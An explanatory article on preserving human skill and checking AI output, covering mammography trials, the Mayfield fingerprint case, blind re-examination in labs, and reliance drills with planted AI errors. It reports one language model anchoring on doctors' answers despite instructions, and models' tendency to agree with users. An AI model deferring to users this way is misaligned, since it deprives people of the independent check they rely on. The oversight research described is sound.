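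This is the strongest evidence that AI can improve screening while people do less of it. But because MASAI combined filtering with a visible score, it can't show whether radiologists needed to see the score to find the extra cancers. Hiding the score until the radiologist had decided might have worked as well or better, but the trial didn't test this.

Neither trial measured whether the radiologists' unaided skill changed. ScreenTrustCAD recorded decisions that radiologists made without seeing the AI's, which is the kind of data needed, but it compared combinations of readers on the same women rather than each radiologist's early and late decisions. MASAI's analyses compared two ways of running a screening programme. Measuring a change in skill would have required tracking the radiologists' unassisted readings over time, or testing them before and after the trial on the same set of mammograms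 with known answers.

The reduction in readings in MASAI may itself affect skill. If a service kept the same staff and screened the same number of women, each radiologist would do 44% fewer readings, all with the AI's help. A service short of radiologists might instead screen more women with the same staff, so that each radiologist read as many mammograms as before. Even then, they would get no unassisted practice unless someone scheduled it.

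### The British trial

A much larger UK trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of about 30 planned sites, as Ghana's The New Statesman reported in *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), had given 1 May as the planned start. Recruitment is due to last until November 2028, and counting interval cancers will take longer, so there are no results yet.

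EDITH plans to include 660,000 women and assigns them by clinic day to one of three methods. In the first, two people read each mammogram without AI. In the second, one person reads it and the AI then checks for cancers that the person might have missed. In the third, the AI rates each mammogram first, then one person reads those rated low-risk and two people read the rest, all knowing the rating. Under both AI methods, disagreements about recall go to arbitration. In the third method, so do mammograms that the AI rates as very likely to show cancer.

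The trial will therefore compare a method that keeps an unaided human judgement on every mammogram with one that doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because the AI-first method also keeps a second human reader for high-risk cases. But if the two methods find similar numbers of cancers, a service that wants to maintain its readers' skills would have a good reason to have a person read each mammogram before the AI does.

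EDITH's main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The registry also lists readers' behaviour and performance, which the researchers will analyse by experience, time on task and number of mammograms read, among other things. It doesn't list a test of whether readers' unaided skill changes after they have used AI. Researchers could test this roughly, because every centre will keep running days without AI throughout the trial. They could check whether the same people find fewer cancers on those days in 2028 than they did before they started using AI. They would have the same difficulty comparing two periods as the Polish colonoscopy researchers, but they would have far more cases and many more readers.

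The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Because of the shortage, any time the AI saves will probably go to reducing delays. Managers who want to reserve some of that time for unassisted reading will have to argue for it separately.

### Why the order matters

The order matters because people are especially prone to automation bias when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience protected readers from some errors, but when the AI understated the risk of something the reader had correctly found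 suspicious, experts deferred to it as often as trainees did.

The fall from 80% to 20% exaggerates the harm, because part of the 80% may come from the AI's help. A fairer comparison is with people working alone. The same review cites a randomized study in which AI with a consistent bias lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points from their unaided level, and the AI's explanations didn't reduce the harm. Sánchez also reports a trial in which doctors trained to use AI still followed its incorrect advice.

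An AI that is usually right can make this worse. In another study in the review, readers did better with a more accurate AI but also became more willing to accept its suggestions. This is reasonable on the whole, but it makes them less likely to catch the errors that a more accurate AI still makes.

A simple precaution is to have readers record a decision before they see the AI's. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a 2008 British study of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, readers noted any abnormalities, then switched on the computer's marks and looked again. They had first practised on sets of cases in which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5%, to teach them to dismiss false marks.

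People who record a decision before seeing the AI's result may still abandon a correct answer afterwards, but there is a record of what they first thought. Trainees have the most to lose if this step is skipped. If software has already moved the urgent scans to the top of the list, a trainee who opens one knows there is something to find and can no longer search it without a hint.

### A trial of first and second opinions

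In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, goes first in diagnosing a case. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and suggested next steps. Two physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing their source.

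In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first wrote their own answers using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google, but no AI. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The AI produced its own analysis and a table comparing it with the doctor's. The table listed each diagnosis, its source (the doctor, the AI or both) and a short critique. The doctors could discuss it with the AI before they kept or changed their answers. They settled any disagreements with the AI themselves, whereas in breast screening a third person does this.

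Doctors scored 75% of the available points before they saw any AI output. Those who gave their own answers before seeing it scored 82% afterward, and those who saw the AI output first scored 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, though the difference between its score and either group's could be due to chance.

Committing first therefore didn't improve the overall score. The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment.

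This is compatible with the mammography experiment. If seeing an answer first makes people more likely to agree with it, they will do better when that answer is better than their own, as it usually was here, and worse when it is worse. Although Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, doctors who had answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after they saw it, and higher in 36%.

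The trial also had a flaw that anyone planning parallel work should avoid. The doctors who went first gave the AI their answers along with the case, and although it was instructed to ignore them, it apparently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had. Everett and colleagues conclude that the AI was anchoring on the doctor's answer. Language models tend to agree with their users, so the safe method is to give the AI the case alone, then compare the answers in a separate step.

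Nobody tested the doctors without AI afterwards, so the trial doesn't show whether either order preserves skill. But only the doctors who went first produced an unaided score, the 75%, and they did so as part of the exercise. A hospital that asked doctors to write down a diagnosis before opening the AI could collect the same kind of score without organizing a separate test. It would have to watch for doctors who answered carelessly because they knew they could change the diagnosis a minute later.

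### What an agreement rate can mean

Organizations that run people and AI in parallel will probably track how often the two agree, because agreement is the easiest thing to count. A simple calculation shows how misleading the agreement rate can be. Suppose every case has a yes-or-no answer, a person is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on cases the AI gets wrong.

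Out of 100 cases, both will be right on 72 (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong on 2 (0.2 × 0.1). Only the AI will be right on 18, and only the person on 8. They agree on 74 cases and disagree on 26. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time, which is more often than either is right alone.

Parallel judgement creates extra work because someone has to settle the 26 disagreements. An adjudicator who settled them all correctly would bring the combined accuracy to 98%. But the AI is right in 18 of the 26, or 69%, so an adjudicator who always sided with it would reach 90%, the same as the AI alone. To improve on the AI, an adjudicator has to be right in more than 69% of disagreements. That may be difficult, since cases that cause disagreement tend to be hard, and it is a good reason to give the job to the most experienced people, as the Danish service did.

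Now suppose the person starts copying the AI. The table shows what happens in 100 cases if the person copies the AI's answer in none of them, a random half, or all of them.

| In 100 cases | Copies none | Copies half | Copies all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI agree | 74 | 87 | 100 |
| Disagreements to settle | 26 | 13 | 0 |
| Both wrong, so nobody checks | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Person's recorded accuracy | 80% | 85% | 90% |

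The number of errors that nobody notices has risen from 2 to 10, and the organization is paying for a second opinion that it no longer gets. Most of these figures still look good to a manager, because the person agrees with the AI more often, there are fewer disagreements to pay for, and the person's recorded accuracy goes up.

The same arithmetic gives a rough warning sign. A person who made no mistakes would agree with this AI only on the 90 cases it gets right. If the errors are independent, no reader can stay above 90% agreement in the long run. A higher rate means the two are making the same mistakes.

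That might also happen without copying, because a faint tumour is hard for both a person and a program to see. If both were wrong on 6 cases instead of 2, with the same individual accuracy as before, they would agree on 82 cases. Even a perfect adjudicator of the disagreements would then reach only 94%, because the 6 cases that both got wrong would not be sent for adjudication. So 98% is a best case for a person and an AI that find the same cases difficult.

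In screening, agreement is even less informative because nearly all the answers are "no". In MASAI, radiologists recalled about 2% of women. Two readers who each picked 2% of women at random would agree on 96% of all the women screened. A service learns more by looking only at the women whom at least one reader wanted to recall and at the cancers found later. To find out whether people are copying the AI, it can hide the AI's answer for some cases and see whether agreement drops.

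### When the AI is far ahead

All this assumes that the person's answer is worth having. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors. The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, and generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

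These figures undermine the case for giving a person an equal vote. If the errors were independent, the doctor would be right and the AI wrong in about 6 of every 100 hard cases, while the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in about 53. That would leave at least 59 disagreements to settle, and more if the two often gave different wrong answers. To match the results of always believing the AI, an adjudicator would need to be right in about 90% of the disagreements where one side had the correct answer. Few hospitals can spare someone that accurate, and such a person might as well make the diagnosis directly.

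epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy because physicians are unreliable judges of when to trust a model. Doctors using the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored no better than the AI alone, which is consistent with that concern.

The Microsoft comparison used generalists working alone, but hospitals usually send cases this hard to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations, and as EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), they couldn't show what would happen to real patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study, but AI is still improving quickly, so it would be unwise to rest the case for parallel work on the hope that the gap between AI and doctors will disappear.

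The gap also varies by task, and it is much smaller in mammography. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a comparison in which one AI did better than 61% of 101 radiologists. It also cites a review in which AI beat human readers in laboratory-style studies but was about level with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening. A person's vote is still useful there, so a hospital might sensibly count it in screening but not in diagnosing rare diseases.

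The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI scientist Pranav Rajpurkar want to divide work between people and AI instead of having both do the same tasks. In Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they suggest, for example, that AI could handle some cases and radiologists others, depending on how complex and clear-cut the cases are. This avoids paying for two answers, and AI can't sway radiologists on the cases they handle alone. But radiologists keep in practice only on the kinds of case they still handle. A radiologist who never sees simple cases may become slow at them, and a trainee may never learn what normal looks like. Rajpurkar accepts that teaching may need a different arrangement. He gives the example of a trauma centre where AI goes first on night-shift chest X-rays, but the physician goes first when training junior doctors.

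The best reply to the objection is that a doctor can write down a diagnosis, see the AI's, and learn from the difference, while the patient's treatment follows whichever answer is more reliable. The exercise is worthwhile if it keeps the doctor able to diagnose, even if the doctor's answers never improve a decision. A hospital could use a sample of cases and avoid delaying urgent ones. But a doctor who is wrong on 64% of the hard cases needs to find out why, and the AI's answer can't replace the confirmed diagnosis, because it is wrong on 17% of them. None of the trials described here tested whether this kind of practice preserves skill.

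Independent human answers can also reveal that an AI has got worse, for instance after a software update or a change of scanner. In the yes-or-no example, if the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 80%, its disagreements with an independent person would rise from 26% to 32% of cases. A department would probably notice that increase across about a thousand cases. If people copied the AI, they would still agree with it on every case, so the department would not notice the drop.

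This works less well when the person's accuracy is low. If a doctor is right on 36% of cases and the AI's accuracy falls by ten points, the share of cases on which both are right falls by less than four points. So the further people fall behind, through lack of practice or because the AI has improved, the more cases a hospital needs to detect a problem from their answers. For very hard diagnoses, the hospital would do better to check the AI against confirmed outcomes, or against specialists who have worked on the case without it.

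## Forensic and cytology laboratories: blind re-examination

Unlike parallel work, blind re-analysis can be done after the AI has finished its reports, so an organization can choose which finished reports to check. Crime laboratories and cervical smear laboratories have long had a second person check finished work. The check's usefulness depends largely on what that person knows about the first result.

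### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. An FBI computer search of millions of stored prints returned 20 candidates for one of the fingerprints. An examiner compared the candidates' prints with it by eye and decided it came from the candidate with the fourth-highest score, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

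On 13 April, the Spanish police told the FBI that their comparison was negative. Two days later, without finding out why, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May and held him for two weeks. On 19 May, the court's independent expert agreed with the FBI, but on the same day the Spanish police said the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

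The Inspector General of the US Department of Justice investigated the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two men's prints were unusually alike, with as many as ten features in similar positions. After finding these, the FBI examiners began to read further features into unclear parts of the Madrid print because Mayfield's print had them there. They also explained away a whole section that didn't fit by supposing that another finger or another person had touched the bag. The Inspector General thought the first examiner would probably have avoided this circular reasoning by recording what was visible in the Madrid print before studying Mayfield's closely.

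FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match, but that examiner knew a colleague had already declared one. Some members of an international panel of fingerprint experts said this knowledge tainted the verification. The Inspector General didn't find enough evidence to say that it caused the mistaken match. The verifier declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, but he had waited to see the original inked prints instead of relying on digital copies, and several colleagues said he wouldn't let another examiner's conclusion influence him. The court's expert, who had no reason to protect the FBI, reached the same wrong answer.

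The point about the expert is weaker than it looks because he was independent of the FBI but not blind. The court had asked him to review the FBI's match, so he too knew the answer he was checking. But a blind examiner would have compared the same two confusingly similar prints and might have made the same mistake, so the case doesn't prove that blinding would have protected Mayfield.

The unit's routine work is better evidence against letting the verifier know the first answer. The unit chief admitted that his high regard for the first two examiners had biased his own review. He also said that since taking over in 2001 he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. This may be partly because examiners take more care when they expect a check. But the agreement alone can't show whether the examiners' work was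 nearly perfect or the verifiers weren't checking much.

### How the FBI blinded the second examiner

By 2011, the FBI had introduced blind verification for the cases it considered riskiest, mainly those in which a conclusion rests on a single print. The Inspector General described the procedure in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). A supervisor picks the second examiner from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard talk about the case. That examiner gets a photograph of the print without the first examiner's marks, and does not get the database screen, which would reveal that a computer had suggested the match.

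Some packages contain prints that the first examiner excluded or couldn't decide on, so the second examiner can't assume there is a match to confirm. The Inspector General had recommended decoy prints for the same purpose, and the FBI tried to make some but found this difficult and slow. Real exclusions seem to have been enough, since examiners said in interviews that they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion.

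When two examiners disagree, they exchange notes and try to settle the matter, and managers step in if they can't. The Inspector General would have preferred to give the prints to new examiners, because one of the original two might persuade the other. The FBI kept the discussion but requires a further blind verification of any identification that results. It also agreed to record every dispute, including those the examiners resolve themselves. All the examiners interviewed in the follow-up had been involved in at least a few disagreements, which suggests that the second examination had become a more serious check.

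### Mock cases in Houston

Real cases have no answer key, so if a blind verifier makes the same mistake as the first examiner, the laboratory won't notice. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), a crime laboratory in Texas, dealt with this by mixing made-up cases in with real ones. It began with toxicology in September 2015 and had added firearms and drugs by December. That month it announced that analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether a case was real or a test. It also introduced blind verification of real firearms cases.

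Staff first study how real evidence in each discipline reaches the laboratory so that they can imitate it. They then make the mock evidence in house, as described by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. Forensic Resources' *The Blind Leading the Blind* explains that managers can pass on a mock case that looks like any other because they stand between the analysts and the laboratory's clients. This arrangement also keeps analysts from hearing information that might sway them, such as a suspect's confession. The analyst examines the evidence and reports a result, which the laboratory compares with the known answer.

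The laboratory's analysts also take the annual proficiency tests that accreditation requires, but they know when they are taking one. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* argues that such tests are of limited use for judging the whole system. The Houston toxicologists received 317 blind blood samples between September 2015 and July 2018, about nine a month. Of these, 89 were negative and 228 contained alcohol at one of five target levels.

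Firearms examiners received far fewer mock cases, only 51 between December 2015 and June 2021, or about one every six weeks. Imitation bullets and cartridge cases are probably harder to prepare than a tube of blood, and each mock case takes time that an examiner could have spent on a real one.

The firearms examiners made 570 determinations in those 51 cases, and the laboratory judged none of them unsatisfactory. If each determination were an independent test, that would put the true error rate below about 0.5%. But the examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. This may have been the right response to poor marks on a bullet, but it also let them avoid some errors by not deciding. Anyone who scores people or an AI should decide beforehand how to count inconclusive answers.

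Analysts who recognize a mock case may take unusual care over it. A laboratory can reduce this problem by asking them to report any case they suspect is a mock, then leaving those cases out of the error rate.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law article about the programme (which by then covered six disciplines), explains that courts cannot judge how much a method's evidence is worth without knowing how often the method gives the wrong answer. Judging an AI's reports likewise requires knowing how often the AI is wrong, and how often the people who check it are.

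### Cervical smears: a second look that isn't blind

In cervical screening, cytotechnologists examine slides under a microscope for abnormal cells. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a laboratory to review at least 10% of the cases that its cytotechnologists call negative. The laboratory must select cases at random, include some from women at higher than average risk, and finish the review before it reports the results. The reviewer must be a supervisor or a suitably experienced cytotechnologist. The regulations do not specify whether the review must be blind.

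The rule covers only slides first read as negative, so reviewers can infer the first result when they receive a slide. Their re-examination is therefore not blind.

This kind of review catches few errors. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed a trial that included 25,124 slides. People rescreening slides by hand missed 73% of the abnormal ones that the first reader had overlooked, more than three times the miss rate of the first reading. They found 11 errors, which implies that they missed about 30 others, and rescreening lowered the laboratory's overall miss rate by less than 1%. An automated system called AutoPap missed 34% of the overlooked slides.

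People probably search a slide less carefully when they know a colleague has called it negative. But slides that one person has missed are also likely to be harder than average, and the trial can't separate the two explanations. If difficulty is the main reason, blinding alone would not bring rescreening up to the standard of the first reading.

A weak second review also makes the first seem better than it is. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009), most US laboratories that use rescreening report finding well over 95% of abnormal smears. In large blinded studies, the figure is around 80%.

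Suppose, for example, that 1,000 smears are abnormal and the staff find 800 of them. A review of a tenth of the negatives will include about 20 of the 200 they missed. If the reviewers recognize 30% of those, they find 6, and the laboratory estimates that it missed 60 in all. It concludes that it finds 93% of abnormal smears, when it actually finds 80%.

Some laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom avoid this by doing the extra check before the full screening. In rapid prescreening, one person looks at each slide for about a minute and records whether it needs review, without marking the slide. A different person then screens the slide fully without knowing the first person's result. If either of them thinks the slide is abnormal, a pathologist decides.

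The abnormal slides that the full screener finds can be used to test the prescreener. Suppose the full screener finds 90, and the prescreener had flagged 45 of them. The prescreener evidently catches about half of abnormal slides. If the prescreener also flagged 5 that the full screener missed, the full screener probably missed about 10 in all, and so found about 90 of 100. This estimate of the full screener's detection rate is still somewhat too high if the same difficult slides fool both people.

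Renshaw and colleagues applied this kind of correction to 51,792 smears at McGill University Health Center in Montreal. The laboratory as a whole found 85% of abnormal smears in one eight-month period and 88% in the next. Individual cytotechnologists found between 64% and 100%, a spread that would matter to anyone trying to keep staff in practice.

Laboratories in Wales gave every negative or inadequate slide a quick second reading, instead of giving 10% of negatives a full one. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, cites earlier research that found this to be as good at preventing missed cases as the 10% method. At least two laboratories added known positive slides to the pile to see whether the reviewers noticed them, much as Houston does with mock cases.

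The choice of slides for re-examination can distort the results as much as the reviewers can. *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists studies from the 1980s and 1990s with published miss rates ranging from less than 1% to 93%. In one random sample of 2,124 negative smears, a reviewer judged 0.2% abnormal. In another study, reviewers re-examined 17 negative smears from women who later had a serious abnormality or cancer, and judged 94% of the smears abnormal or at least suspicious.

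Those women were much more likely to have had abnormal cells, and a reviewer who knows about the later diagnosis also has a reason to see them. An organization that re-examines its AI's reports only after a complaint will get a similarly inflated error rate, so it should count those cases separately from a random sample.

### A procedure for AI reports

An organization could adapt these methods to AI-written reports. This is a proposal based on the experience of the laboratories, which used the methods to check people's conclusions. The organization would need a coordinator who doesn't do the re-analysis.

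1. The coordinator draws a random sample of finished reports, if possible before anyone acts on them. The sample includes reports in which the AI found a problem as well as those in which it found none. Otherwise the reviewer can guess the answer, as with cervical smears.
2. The coordinator removes the AI's conclusion and reasoning, along with any highlighting, risk score or file name that might give them away.
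3. A person from another team receives the original material and the original question. This person works without AI and notes the evidence before settling on a conclusion.
4. The reviewer submits a dated answer that nobody can change afterwards. Only then does the coordinator compare it with the AI's, using a written definition of what counts as a difference.
5. A third person settles each difference from the source material. The two answers should carry no labels, because someone who knows which one came from the AI may favour it or be too suspicious of it.
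6. The coordinator logs the cause of each difference, such as an AI error, a reviewer's error, missing material or an ambiguous question. The log also counts the agreements and the cases that nobody could decide.

The reviewer sees no AI advice, so this isn't a reliance drill, but the coordinator can still add a few old cases with known answers to the reviewers' pile, as Houston and the Welsh laboratories did. Without them, the organization can't reliably tell how many errors its reviewers catch.

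### What a 10% sample finds

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 reports a month and 1% of them, or 10, are wrong. Reviewers re-analyse a random 10% of the reports and catch 80% of the errors in that sample. On average, the sample contains one wrong report, so the reviewers catch 0.8 errors a month.

The chance that a given wrong report is in the sample and that the reviewer catches it is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, so it is missed 92% of the time. The chance that all ten wrong reports are missed is about 0.92^10, or 43%, which leaves a 57% chance that the reviewers catch at least one.

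The table shows how the result changes with the size of the sample, the skill of the reviewers and the AI's error rate.

| AI reports that are wrong | Share re-analysed | Errors caught when met | Errors found per month | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 80% | 0.8 | 57% |
| 1% | 10% | 27% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1% | 30% | 80% | 2.4 | 94% |
| 3% | 10% | 80% | 2.4 | 92% |
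| 1% | 100% | 80% | 8 | almost 100% |

The 27% comes from manual rescreening of cervical smears. If reviewers of AI reports did as badly, they would find an error about once every four months.

Even with good reviewers, more than nine of the ten wrong reports go out each month, and the organization does 125 re-analyses for every error it finds. If the aim is to stop errors, the organization would do better to re-analyse the reports that could do most harm, or to try the Welsh approach. A quick check of all 1,000 reports that caught 30% of errors would find three a month. But people who only skim reports don't practise the whole analysis, and they aren't blind if they are skimming the AI's text.

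The sample is more useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong, although this takes time. If reviewers find no errors in a month, the error rate could still be nearly 4%. After a year, they will have re-analysed 1,200 reports. If they have found 10 errors and catch 80% of those present, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 1.9%. That is precise enough to decide whether the AI is fit for a task, but not to detect a small change after a software update.

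Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly dispute 5% of the correct reports, the third person will receive about six differences a month, and the AI will be at fault in only one of them. The other five are useful for keeping people's skills, because they show which analysts are struggling and with what kind of case, though managers may see the low share of AI errors as a reason to stop.

If ten analysts share 100 re-analyses a month, each gets ten for practice, with feedback whenever the third person finds them wrong. It is unknown whether that is enough to preserve skill. The improvement at McGill from 85% to 88% happened while staff were prescreening every day, but prescreening may not have caused it, because the second period included more people and there was no comparison laboratory.

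### Where blind re-analysis fails

Reviewers are likely to be tempted to use the same AI that wrote the report, since re-analysis by hand is slow and they use the AI for the rest of their work. If they did this in half of their cases and accepted its answer, they would catch 40% of the errors they met instead of 80%, and find 0.4 a month. A manager who still assumed they caught 80% would conclude that the AI's error rate had halved. A different AI model is not a safe substitute, because it may make some of the same mistakes and the reviewer still gets no unassisted practice. Reviewers could work on computers without access to AI, and the coordinator could include some cases that the AI is known to get wrong. If a reviewer keeps giving the AI's wrong answer to these, the coordinator should ask how they reached it.

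The AI may also have selected the material that the reviewer sees. The Mayfield case involved an older version of this problem. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so the computer could return only wrong candidates. The search was designed to find the closest prints, and in a database that large, one was close enough to mislead experts. The Inspector General didn't think the examiners had relied too much on the technology, but did warn that such searches require particular care. A second examiner who receives only the computer's candidate might reject it, but can't find a better one that the search left out.

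Similarly, an AI might read 5,000 documents and base its report on 20 of them. A reviewer who receives only those 20 can check the reasoning but will miss whatever the AI overlooked in the rest. To test the selection, someone has to start from the original question and search the whole collection. This may take days, so an organization might do it for only a few reports a year. It might also record the results separately from those of ordinary re-analyses.

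Some cases have no agreed right answer. At McGill, the pathologist's opinion was treated as correct, and the cytotechnologists varied widely in how often they used the borderline category. In one period, some used it slightly less often than the definite categories of abnormality, while others used it more than four times as often as those categories. Two cytotechnologists can therefore see the same cells and still disagree about the slide.

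A difference between one reviewer and the AI means little in such cases. The organization can give some of these cases to two or three people who each work blind. If they disagree with one another as often as they disagree with the AI, the log should record the range of answers rather than count the differences as AI errors. The organization may also need to write a clearer question or tell whoever uses the report that experts disagree.

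## Surprise withdrawal of AI and planted errors

People who do blind re-analysis know they are working without the AI, but in ordinary work an AI can fail without warning. It may stop in the middle of a shift or give a wrong answer that looks as convincing as its right ones. Two published proposals would have employers stage these failures as unannounced drills. Ong and colleagues, the eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, suggest switching the AI off for "surprise breaks". *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) suggests planting mistakes in the AI's advice.

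As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a workplace pilot of either design with AI. The closest evidence comes from two older drills that employers run on a large scale. One uses fictional weapons in airport X-ray images, and the other uses fake scam emails.

### What each drill tests

Withdrawing the AI without warning tests whether people can do the work alone, while planting an error in its output tests whether they notice its mistakes as they use it. Someone may pass one test and fail the other. A hospital pharmacist who can work out a dose by hand might still approve a wrong one because the software has been right for months. A colleague might notice at once that the dose is ten times the usual one but be unable to calculate the right dose without the software.

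| | Notices planted errors | Misses planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Works well without AI** | Can do the work and checks the AI | Can do the work but may not be checking |
| **Works badly without AI** | Can catch some errors but can't replace the AI | May lack the skill needed to check |

Someone who misses a planted error might have got the case wrong without the AI too, so the miss doesn't prove over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues therefore call people who fail a drill only "potentially" over-reliant. A record of how those people do on similar cases without the AI would help show whether they rely on it too much.

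### Surprise breaks

Surprise breaks from AI are a small part of Ong and colleagues' plan, which is based on pilots' training and starts with measuring doctors' performance. Hospitals eagerly benchmark AI systems but rarely do the same for doctors who have passed their final exams. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme is an exception, because it regularly tests the people who grade its images. Ong and colleagues propose quotas of cases handled without AI, which would give hospitals a baseline for other doctors too.

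Ong and colleagues' plan also includes simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians learn when to trust it, question it or override it. Pilots already have to train in simulators, which the plan puts at 48 hours every three years in the European Union. Some eye surgeons rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery, though usually informally. Ong and colleagues think it is harder to learn when to trust generative AI than it was to learn this for automation in aviation. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. A language model can give a confident wrong answer with no warning that it has reached its limits.

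Ong and colleagues devote only one sentence to surprise breaks from AI, which they intend for workplaces where AI has become routine. They also recommend debriefs in which clinicians reflect on decisions they made with AI. They don't say how long a break should last, how often to hold one, who may cancel it or what should happen to a doctor who does badly. They cite Hunter and colleagues for the idea of surprise breaks, whose drills instead leave the AI running and plant errors in its advice. A hospital that wanted to try a surprise break would therefore have to write most of the procedure itself.

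The hospital would also have to decide whether the withdrawal needs to be a surprise. People who know that the AI will be off on Thursday can postpone difficult cases or look up what they have forgotten, so an announced session may make them seem more prepared than they usually are. That preparation is useful if the aim is practice, so surprise is mainly worth the extra risk when the hospital wants to test how ready people are.

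*AI Can't Be Agile for You*, by the Agile Business Consortium, describes an unplanned break that began on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for all customers to comply with a US export-control order. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The article says, without giving figures, that some organizations had people who could pick up the work, while others had nobody who remembered how to do it. Many customers could presumably have switched to another company's model and kept working without testing anyone's skill. A planned break therefore has to cover every AI tool that staff can reach.

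An easier exercise is to talk the problem through. The Australian government's *Test your scenario* offers guided discussions in which a team works out what it would do if something went wrong with its AI. These discussions can reveal that nobody knows who is responsible for the backup plan, but they don't test whether anyone can do the work without the AI.

### A reliance drill, step by step

Hunter and colleagues describe their drill in much more detail, as a sequence of five steps. Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients' emails.

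Investigators first have to decide what kind of mistake to plant. It must not be too obvious, but it must be serious enough to make the AI's answer worse than the one the person would have produced alone. In patient emails, accuracy matters more than speed, so any mistake that could affect a patient's health is serious enough. Where speed also matters, a quick answer with a small flaw may still be better than a slow, perfect one, so the investigators have to judge how serious the mistake should be. If they can't set a threshold, they can plant mistakes ranging from slight to glaring and see which ones people miss.

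Planted errors are easy to produce. Hunter and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o Mini, an exam question about a patient's heart sounds, along with a hidden instruction to give a convincing wrong answer. The model gave the wrong heart condition, with an explanation. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

The second step is a risk assessment. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, while a drill in a training room is the safest. The choice depends on how sure the investigators are that they can stop the drill before it hurts anyone. They should be less sure when people work under time pressure, when decisions are irreversible and when there are few other safeguards. A manager can secretly time the drills to avoid emergencies, or doctors can be allowed to suspend them. Hunter and colleagues would never plant errors in live nuclear command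 systems, and they would use only a training environment to drill military operators who watch for threats.

In the third step, the investigators run the drill. In the email example, the AI adds a small medical error to about one draft in a thousand, and the email system blocks sending during the drill. If the doctor tries to send the faulty draft, the system flags it. Hunter and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of the paper that the system could also tell the doctor about the error at that moment.

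The fourth step is to look for harm. If someone followed the faulty advice, the investigators have to find and correct the consequences. They also watch for indirect effects, such as staff anxiety, excessive distrust of the AI, or a move to unmonitored AI tools that the drills don't cover. A debrief after each drill explains its purpose and is meant to keep people from drawing the wrong lesson.

In the last step, the organization first warns people who failed and tells them what they missed. Those who keep failing take a course on methods such as checklists and guided reflection. If many people fail, the organization should consider whether the way it uses AI is the problem. It could add safeguards, have the AI explain its reasoning or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

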